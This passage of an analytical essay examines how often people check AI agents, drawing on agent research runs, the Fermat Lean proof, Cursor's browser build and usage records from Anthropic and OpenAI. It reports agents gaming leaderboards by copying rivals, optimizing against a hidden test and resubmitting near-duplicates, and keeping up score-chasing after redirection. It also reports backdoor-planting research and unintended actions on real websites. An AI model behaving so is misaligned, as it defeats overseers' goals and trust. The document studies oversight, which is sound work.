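In August 2026, one person described a personal project in which Claude Fable had to write a program that redraws a picture as closely as possible using polygons. The agent could make 20 submissions, each of which returned a score on hidden validation images. According to the instructions, this score was only a proxy, and the real goal was to do well on a separate test set. The agent's last 13 submissions all used the same algorithm with different seeds.

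The best of 13 equally good attempts will score about 1.7 standard deviations above their average on the validation images, and little of that lead will carry over to new images. Telling the agent what mattered was not enough. A check after the ninth or tenth submission would have caught the pattern, as would a program that flags near-identical submissions.

The project's owner was replying to a report from a team that uses agents to research AI alignment, or how to get AI systems to do what people intend. The team had described three tasks. Four to six Claude agents usually worked on each task for about 16 hours and made a couple of hundred submissions. A hidden test scored every submission, and a leaderboard showed the results to all the agents.

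On the first task, teaching a model some invented concepts, the score rose steadily and the researcher in charge thought the run had gone well. The team then questioned the agents. One had killed its own run to copy a competitor's work. Another had stopped using the practice test and was optimizing directly against the hidden one. A third had decided the hidden score was mostly noise and submitted more than ten near-duplicates, hoping for a lucky result.

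The team questions an agent by copying its conversation partway through the run and asking the copy what it is working on and whether it would behave differently without competition. A second model rates, from 0 to 100, how well the agent's goal and behaviour fit what the researcher wanted. This doesn't disturb the run, and the team can do it afterwards from the saved record. On another task, the ratings also revealed useful work in a run that the researcher had dismissed.

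The answers are weak evidence, though, because an agent can lie, as the team acknowledges. A commenter also pointed out that an agent's reply to a direct question partly reflects what it expects the questioner to want, and that asking about competition is a strong hint. The hint can change the answer but not the run, because the original agent never sees the question. The submissions are better evidence, because ten near-duplicates in a row are suspicious whatever the agent says about them. A low rating is most useful for deciding which part of the log to read.

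Checking on the agents didn't always help either. On the most open-ended task, the agents had to collect evidence for a claim and write a blog post, which AI judges scored. After about 150 submissions, the post had hardly changed. The agents had worked out that the judges' scores were noisy and kept resubmitting the same text. The team asked for real research, but the agents put their original instruction to maximize the score first. A researcher probably has to change the scoring or restart the run in this case, since the leaderboard keeps reinforcing the original instruction even after a new message.

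A rerun of that task gives some support to restarting. One agent restarted with a fresh context, stopped resubmitting its rivals' work and began collecting data from a research forum. After losing first place on the leaderboard, it went straight back to chasing the score. A fresh context may therefore have contributed to the gain in Prolific's conversation too, but in the rerun the change in behavior didn't last while the incentive stayed the same.

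In the run the team considered best, the agents had to plant a backdoor in a model (a hidden behaviour that a particular input triggers) and make it survive further training. Their leaderboard scores reached the maximum almost at once, so the metric could no longer measure progress. The agents then built harder tests of their own and used them to find a method that worked. A second run with one agent fewer went much the same way. The team thinks the agents pursued the real goal because they no longer had a score to chase. The other two tasks fit that explanation, but the three differ in too many ways for a proper comparison.

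### The proof of Fermat's Last Theorem

In August 2026, dozens of Claude agents rewrote a simplified version of Andrew Wiles's 1995 proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. Anthropic reports that the agents worked largely autonomously for 11 days and proved 29,500 intermediate theorems. That is nearly two theorems a minute, too fast for anyone to have followed the work as it happened.

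The specification was unusually precise. According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean*, people wrote the one-line statement of the theorem and no other mathematics. Tianyi Peng, the researcher directing the run, gave what Anthropic calls "occasional high-level instructions" during it. Anthropic doesn't say how many, but it quotes two, both about the order of the work, which Lean can't evaluate. One gave priority to a construction called the Jacobian, and the other asked the agents to finish Mazur's theorem soon.

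The most important human decision came between attempts, when the team moved the agents to a platform called Prove2Me. In the early attempts, the agents had lost track of the project's state and stopped working together effectively. DAPLab (2026), the Columbia University group behind Prove2Me, describes it as a single tree of mathematical statements linked by Lean proofs. Agents could look up which statements still needed a proof, split a hard one into parts, and reuse what others had finished.

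Lean almost completely replaces human checks for logical errors. Each check takes almost none of the researcher's time and catches every invalid step, so under the earlier model the best interval between checks is a single proof. Checking each proof also keeps its errors from carrying over into later ones.

Lean doesn't check whether a statement is worth proving, or whether it is true before someone tries to prove it, so an agent could spend days on a false one. Other agents therefore usually reviewed each statement before work on it began, and they caught several false ones. On the last day, one reviewer passed a false lemma, but another found a counterexample before anyone had written a proof that relied on it. These reviews served the same purpose as the gate before an expensive training job, except that the reviewers were agents.

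The agents' time estimates would have been a poor guide to when a person should check on them. On the fifth morning, the shared plan allowed one to three weeks for the rest of the argument for Mazur's theorem, but the agents finished it that evening. On the tenth day, one agent took just over two hours to finish a step that another had expected to take weeks.

The final result also needed a separate check because Prove2Me had tested each proof individually, assuming the statements below it. When it marked the theorem as proved, an agent told the team to describe the result as pending an independent recheck. The team recompiled all 29,511 theorems outside the platform, then built the whole proof as one project. They also checked it with two outside tools, one of which confirmed that the agents had proved exactly the intended statement without extra assumptions. This matters because Lean would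 also accept a valid proof of a slightly different statement.

The proof is correct but hard to use. It has 13 million lines and no comments, and many of its theorems cover only the special cases the argument needs. About two in five theorem statements inside the proof files repeat one from another file word for word. After an update to Lean and its main library, 19% of the proof files needed individual repairs. Nobody had asked the agents for a readable or reusable proof, and Lean doesn't check for either. The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it* reports that Kevin Buzzard, who leads a human effort to formalize the theorem, thinks we learn nothing about mathematics from the result but a great deal about what formalization can now do.

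Anthropic later repeated the project without a researcher steering. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) describes how 1,000 agents running an early version of that model finished in 28.7 hours. They used a third as many output tokens as the original project, and their proof was a seventh as long. The only messages during the run were 19 automatic reminders of the time left, which encouraged the lead agent to keep going.

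This doesn't show that Peng's instructions were unnecessary, because the new team had a better model and started with a list of 60 statements to prove, a one-sentence sketch of the route, the necessary definitions and 47 lemmas that the first team had proved. The instructions now included much of what people and agents had worked out during the first project. Using the first run's log this way is a good way to prepare a second run of the same kind.

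### A week building a web browser

Cursor, a company that makes an AI code editor, used agents to build a web browser. Lin reports in *Towards self-driving codebases* that the system ran continuously for a week, and that nobody at Cursor had to intervene once it had started. It made about 10 million tool calls and peaked at around 1,000 commits (saved changes to the code) an hour.

The agents had fixed roles. Planners divided the work, and each worker completed one task on its own copy of the code, then sent the planner a report with its findings and concerns. Cursor had first tried letting agents of equal rank coordinate through a shared file, but they blocked one another and avoided difficult tasks. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) similarly reports that agents cooperate well when they can treat one another as tools with defined inputs and outputs,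 but badly as peers without a clear hierarchy.

People checked on the agents between runs, when they read the logs and rewrote the instructions. Lin found that unclear instructions did more damage at this scale because so many agents followed them. When told to implement web standards, the agents worked extensively on features that few sites use. They also relied on outside code, although the browser was supposed to be built from scratch, until later instructions listed the libraries they couldn't use. The architecture of the first simple version couldn't be extended into a full browser, which Lin blames on the original specification.

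A person who knew browsers might have caught the problem with that architecture by reviewing the first plan for perhaps an hour, but Cursor found it in the finished code. In a later run, the agents corrected the mistake by splitting the code into many separate parts. This left the code badly broken at first, but they got it working again within a few days. Where computing is cheap and the instructions are right, agents can repair a large mistake that would be too expensive for people to fix by hand.

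Cursor also found that checks can slow agents down too much. When it required every commit to be free of errors, one typo could hold up hundreds of workers, and many of them rushed to fix the same fault. A single agent that approved all changes also caused delays. Cursor removed both checks and accepted a small, steady rate of errors, which Lin suggests cleaning up in a final pass before any release. This works for errors that other agents will notice and fix, but it wouldn't have protected the project from the wrong architecture, which every worker was building on.

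The browser's quality is hard to judge because Lin gives no overall score, and the number of commits measures activity more than progress. Lin calls the code almost entirely runnable, but says that Cursor expected imperfections and never meant outsiders to use the browser. Agents missed memory leaks and deadlocks (where parts of a program wait for each other forever) that a person using the browser would have noticed.

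In a similar project at Anthropic, sixteen agents wrote a compiler, a program that turns source code into something a computer can run. The compiler was 100,000 lines long, cost about $20,000, and could build the Linux operating system on three types of processor. The engineer in charge put much of the effort into automatic tests that kept the agents on track without a person watching. A browser could have such tests too, but they would be less conclusive, because speed and the choice of which features matter are harder to judge as pass or fail.

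In all these projects, mistakes mainly wasted work. Anthropic reported in October 2026 that unattended agents had also taken unintended actions on real websites outside their task, and reviewing the final result can't undo those actions. In the second Fermat run, each agent therefore worked in a closed environment without internet access, and an automatic classifier examined every command and file edit before it ran.

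## What usage records from AI companies show

Most people who use agents never start a long unattended run. In Claude Code, the typical turn lasts about 45 seconds, according to Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a study of millions of interactions between people and agents. A company that runs an agent can count how often ordinary users step in, which benchmarks and reports of single projects can't show.

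### Turns in Claude Code

In Anthropic's data, the median turn stayed between 40 and 55 seconds for several months, and most other percentiles were also stable. But the 99.9th percentile, the length that one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026. By February it had fallen to about 42 minutes.

Users' habits may have changed more than the steady median suggests. New users give the agent less freedom, and the number of users doubled between January and mid-February, so existing users could have let the agent work for longer each turn without moving the median. Faster models also finish the same work in a shorter turn. Anthropic thinks the new users partly explain the fall after mid-January, and that people may also have returned from holiday hobby projects to more tightly defined work.

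Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 sessions between October 2025 and April 2026. A typical session has about four turns. In each turn, Claude takes around ten actions, such as reading a file or running a command, and writes 2,400 words on average. Long turns pull that average up, but reading 2,400 words takes about ten minutes, so many people who look at the work after every turn are probably skimming it.

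### Fewer approvals, more interruptions

When Anthropic collected the data for its first study, Claude Code asked permission before each action unless the user had changed the settings. People with fewer than 50 sessions automatically approved every action in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. But experienced users also interrupted Claude Code more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions.

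Both can rise together because refusing a permission request and interrupting a run are two ways to stop the same mistake. Suppose Claude is about to rerun a six-hour job with the wrong data. A new user sees the permission request and refuses it, so doesn't need to interrupt. An experienced user who has turned the requests off sees the job start and interrupts it. Anthropic concludes that people move from approving each action to watching the work and stepping in when something goes wrong.

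That is plausible, but the two averages don't show that the same people do both. Some experienced users might leave the agent alone while others interrupt it constantly. Experienced users may also attempt harder tasks, as Anthropic acknowledges, and so have more to correct. People with 750 sessions are also unusual. Everyone in this part of the data had signed up after 19 September 2025, so they must have averaged about five sessions a day. They may have been more willing than most to trust the agent from the start.

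Anthropic found that when customers built their own agents on its models, a person was involved in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks and 67% on the most complex. Both figures are upper limits, because Claude classified the actions and sometimes labeled a person as involved when no one was. Approving every step becomes impractical when a task has many steps, so people may be giving up approvals on complex tasks without deciding that those tasks are safe.

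An interruption comes too late if the agent has already done something that can't be undone. Anthropic estimates that 0.8% of these customers' agent actions are irreversible, such as emailing a client. If the share were the same in Claude Code, where a typical session has about 40 actions, requiring approval only for irreversible actions would stop the agent about once every three sessions.

### Who stops the work, and why

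Claude stops to ask for clarification more often than people interrupt it, and more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. Anthropic had Claude sort 500,000 interruptions and 500,000 completed turns by the reason for stopping. The most common reasons were:

| Why Claude stopped | Share | Why people interrupted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| To offer a choice between approaches | 35% | To supply missing technical context or a correction | 32% |
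| To get diagnostic information or test results | 21% | Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much | 17% |
| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% | They had enough help to carry on alone | 7% |
| To ask for missing passwords or access | 12% | They wanted to do the next step themselves | 7% |
| To get approval before acting | 11% | To change the requirements | 5% |

About a third of interruptions supply a fact, like the one about the March labels, or correct a mistake. Since people interrupt 5–9% of turns, these interruptions occur in only about 2–3% of all turns. The rate of correction must be higher, because a person can also wait a few seconds for the turn to end and put the correction in the next message. At least 14% of interruptions happened because the person had enough help or wanted to take over, not because of a mistake.

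Some of these stops don't require anyone's judgement at the time. A researcher preparing an overnight run can supply passwords and grant permissions beforehand, which would prevent many of the stops in the last two rows of Claude's list. A time limit can end a job that hangs. But in the largest group of stops, Claude offers the user a choice between approaches, and she may not be able to choose before the agent has looked at the problem.

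Claude asks more questions on complex tasks, which suggests that it has some sense of when it is unsure. But complex tasks also give it more reasons to ask, and Anthropic warns that Claude may ask needless questions or stop at the wrong moments. The records also can't be used to count the questions Claude should have asked but didn't. HiL-Bench could count these because its researchers had themselves hidden the gaps in its tasks.

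### What experts leave to the agent

In the second study, a model listed the meaningful decisions in each session and judged who had made them. People made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as which approach to take and what counts as finished, but only 20% of the execution decisions, which concern how to carry out the plan. Claude took about eight actions per message when people kept most of the execution decisions, and about 16 when Claude made most of the planning decisions.

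The model also rated how well each person seemed to know the task at hand. An accountant who knows exactly which rules a script must enforce can count as an expert without knowing the programming language. Claude took about five actions per message for novices and 12 for experts.

Much of that gap comes from differences in the work. When Anthropic compared similar tasks, users and models, each step up the five-point scale came with 9% more actions, or about 40% more from novice to expert, compared with a raw gap of 140%. Knowing the subject still seems to go with longer stretches of agent work, but the link is far weaker than in the raw comparison.

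Experts also got better results. Anthropic counted a session as a *verified success* if the model rated the user's goal as achieved and there was firm evidence, such as passing tests, saved code or the user's confirmation.

| Outcome | Novices | More knowledgeable users |
|---|---|---|
| Verified success | 15% | 28–33% (intermediate and above) |
| At least partial success | 77% | 91–92% (intermediate and above) |
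| Verified success after trouble, such as errors or failed tests | 4% | 15% (experts) |
| Given up after trouble, with no code written | 19% | 5–7% (everyone above novice) |

Most of the improvement came between the novice and intermediate levels. Training as a programmer mattered less. In sessions that produced code, people in software jobs reached verified success 34% of the time, compared with 29% for everyone else.

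This fits the idea that someone who knows the subject can give better instructions and catch more mistakes, and so can check less often. But the ratings are partly circular. The model judged expertise by how precise the instructions were, what the user asked Claude to verify, and whether the user corrected Claude or Claude corrected the user. It then judged success from the same transcript. If a knowledgeable person gives vague instructions and misses Claude's mistakes in one session, the model may rate that session as a novice's failure. The study therefore doesn't show how much the same person would gain from learning more about the subject.

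### Fewer interventions inside Anthropic

Between August and December 2025, the average number of times Anthropic's own staff intervened in a Claude Code session fell from 5.4 to 3.3, while the success rate on the hardest tasks doubled. These two figures may describe different work, because the success rate covers only the hardest of four task categories, while the intervention count is an average per session. Claude also judged how hard the tasks were and whether they succeeded.

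The 39% fall is still large. Better models, better instructions and easier tasks could all have contributed. But the count covers only interventions, so people may have checked as often as before.

*OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (The Rundown AI, 2026) reports a more recent measure from Anthropic. In August 2026, Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development work, weighted by the time it would take people, up from under 1% in February. Claude led a task if it completed most of it from a broad instruction, under human supervision. People therefore handed over more of the work, but the measure doesn't show how often they checked on it.

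### Interventions at OpenAI

In its September 2026 report, OpenAI looked at tasks its researchers gave to coding agents. Over the previous six months, more than half of the successful tasks that OpenAI estimated would take a person four to eight hours involved at least one intervention. Fortune (2026) mistook this estimate for the time the agents spent.

The November report counted tasks that agents completed with no intervention at all. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives these estimates:

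| Estimated human time | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Some of the other 54% of the shorter tasks succeeded after a person stepped in. Udinmwen wrongly counts every task that didn't succeed unassisted as a failure, writing that agents fail 75% of the time on code for running trained models because their unassisted success rate was 25%.

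If errors come at a constant rate, the rise from 23% to 46% means the error rate almost halved in seven months. By the square-root rule, the best interval between checks would be nearly 40% longer. The rise in the longer band implies about the same change.

But a constant error rate doesn't fit both bands. If 46% of tasks succeed at one length, a constant rate implies that only about 21% should succeed at twice that length, and OpenAI found 35%. This could be because the tasks are a mixture of easy and hard ones, as in METR's data, or because researchers only hand over a long task when they have good reason to think the agent can do it.

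Agents succeeded without help at 79% of tasks involving watching training runs, but at 25% of tasks involving code that runs trained models. A researcher who checked on both at the same interval would probably check the first too often or the second too rarely. The higher success rate also matters for oversight because an agent that watches a training run can save a person from having to do it, though agents don't complete about one in five of these tasks alone.

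OpenAI's researchers couldn't steer all of their agents' work closely. In October, agents ran for an average of 5.7 eight-hour workdays per researcher per day, and over two thirds of researchers averaged a daily peak of at least four agents running at once. A researcher who spent a full eight-hour day supervising that average amount of work would have about ten minutes for each hour of it. Heavy users probably account for much of the total. At list prices, the median researcher used $2,400 worth of agent work a day, while the researcher at the 90th percentile used $23,000 worth.

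Researchers who ran many agents did not necessarily trust them to choose what to study. In interviews, researchers criticized the agents' research judgement and complained about "AI slop", according to The Rundown AI. They said the ideas they discussed for GPT-6 Astra came from people, but that Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, had helped produce key insights for GPT-6.2 Astra. One researcher had "no confidence" that people's advantage in ideas would last. The September usage data showed a similar division of labour, with high-level planning making up only a tiny share of what the agents wrote.

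Academic scientists also leave many answers without a follow-up. Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026), in *Science at the Frontier*, analyzed over half a million messages from 1,819 scientists using ChatGPT. On average, the scientists asked for clarification, checking or revision after about a third of their requests. Within the same kind of task, they did so more often when the request needed more scientific expertise. The scientists mostly wanted help with reading and writing rather than long agent runs, and the messages don't show checks made outside the chat, such as against a textbook. Still, the pattern suggests that people pay more attention where the work is harder to get right.

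### What the counts leave out

People get better at choosing which tasks to give an agent, which can raise its success rate even if the agent doesn't improve. Suppose agents can do 70% of routine tasks alone but only 10% of difficult ones. If routine tasks go from 22% to 60% of what researchers delegate, unassisted success rises from 23% to 46%. OpenAI warned that a change in the mix of tasks may have contributed to its results. The agents certainly improved over those months, but the records don't show how much of the reported rise came from that improvement.

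Some recorded interventions may also have been unnecessary. A researcher may have stepped in out of impatience or because she enjoyed that part of the work, in which case OpenAI's count of unassisted successes leaves out a task the agent could have finished alone. The bias can also go the other way, since people are more likely to leave an agent alone on tasks they expect to go well. Without an experiment that assigns checks at random, we can't tell which effect is larger.

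Usage records don't capture checks that lead to no intervention, which is their most important omission for choosing how often to check. One researcher might read the log every ten minutes, find no problem and type nothing. Another might start the same task and go to lunch. Both runs would be recorded as successes without an intervention, although the first took up much of the researcher's attention.

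OpenAI estimates task lengths instead of timing people, and uses an AI classifier to judge whether a task succeeded. In the methods appendix to its September report, OpenAI says that success rates could be more useful than counts of code, but are hard to develop and validate. It counts everyone in the research organization as a researcher, including managers and people who build infrastructure, and says that its usage figures cover most but not all use of coding agents. The appendix doesn't include the classifier's error rate or a precise definition of an intervention. OpenAI changed its method for the November comparison, so subtracting one report's figures from the other's would be a mistake.

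OpenAI also excluded tasks with uncertain outcomes from its September success rates. That is reasonable for measuring success, but it probably removes much of the open-ended research where an agent can pursue the wrong question unnoticed. AI judges elsewhere have overrated even finished work, such as NORA's reports. OpenAI's success rates are therefore better evidence about tasks with clear results than about research whose value is still unsettled.

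Unattended runs are also missing from much of Anthropic's data. Both of its studies measured turns or messages in interactive sessions, where a person types to Claude. The later study excludes programs that start Claude without anyone at the keyboard, although Anthropic says such use is a substantial share of activity. A researcher who starts overnight runs from a script might appear in these records only for the sessions she steers closely.

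Both companies sell agents, and customers who give agents longer runs buy more computing. Both have published unflattering figures about their products, including OpenAI's 25%. But they choose what to measure and release, and outside review can't always make up for that. Anthropic gave METR access to internal information for the *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), then redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying the information could help other developers move faster. METR was free to disclose the redactions and publish its main conclusions about risk, but readers can't check the redacted evidence.

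### Could people give agents more autonomy?

Anthropic argues that people give agents less autonomy than the agents can handle, and calls this gap a "deployment overhang". Part of its evidence is that the longest turns grew smoothly over time. If capability set the limit, Anthropic would expect turn lengths to jump whenever a better model came out. The smooth growth suggests that people were slowly learning to trust models that could already do more.

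A smooth rise has other explanations, though. Users don't all adopt a new model or find harder work for it on the day it comes out, so a sudden improvement can produce a gradual change in use. Anthropic also improves Claude Code daily, and it plotted a seven-day average, which smooths out sudden changes. The longest turns got shorter after mid-January, without any sign that the models had become less capable. A change in users and projects could have caused that drop, and a similar change could have contributed to the earlier rise. Turn length also doesn't show whether the agent succeeded.

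The argument also draws on figures from Anthropic's own staff, who intervened less while success on hard tasks rose. Giving Claude more freedom evidently didn't prevent better results. But if the models improved over the same months, staff may have been giving each one about as much freedom as it could handle. To establish an overhang, Anthropic would need to show that the August model could have done the work under the December level of supervision.

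Anthropic then compares its turn lengths with METR's estimate that Claude Opus 4.5 had a time horizon of nearly five hours. Only one Claude Code turn in a thousand lasted longer than about 42 minutes, which makes people look very cautious. In a footnote, Anthropic says it doesn't try to reason across the two measures, but in the main text it concludes that together they suggest people give models too little latitude.

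The comparison is weak because the five hours are human working time and the 42 minutes are elapsed time. An agent that works seven times as fast as a person would do about five hours of human work in 42 minutes. At ten times human speed, it would do seven hours' worth, which is longer than the tasks METR would expect it to fail half the time. The longest turns might therefore be evidence of too much autonomy as easily as too little.

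A turn can also be short because the task is small, rather than because someone held the agent back. If a user asks Claude to rename a variable, Claude finishes in a few seconds, and a perfectly reliable agent would take just as long. To measure unused autonomy, Anthropic would have to count the turns that people ended early or split up because they didn't trust the agent with the whole task. Some turns also end because Claude asks a question, and the comparison leaves out the long runs that people start from scripts.

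Even with matching units, a time horizon isn't a safe length for an unattended run, and Anthropic calls METR's test setting idealized. Using the newer 27-hour horizon from Kinniment and colleagues would make the apparent gap much wider, but the comparison would still have the same problems.

OpenAI's records allow a somewhat better comparison because they can be used to estimate success on work that people actually delegated. In October, agents completed just under half of two-to-four-hour tasks without help. Taken at face value, this means they succeed half the time on tasks of around three hours, compared with 27 hours for METR's horizon. The three-hour estimate is probably too low, because a task with any intervention, needed or not, isn't counted as a success. Still, it gives little support to the idea that researchers could safely leave agents alone on 27-hour tasks.

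Anthropic has a much stronger case when it uses its findings to argue against rules that would make people approve every action. Claude Code users approve nearly all routine permission requests, and the testers in Anthropic's later experiment missed most of the dangerous ones. These findings don't show that people could stop giving direction. Users still make most of the planning decisions, and they interrupt most often to correct Claude or give it missing information.
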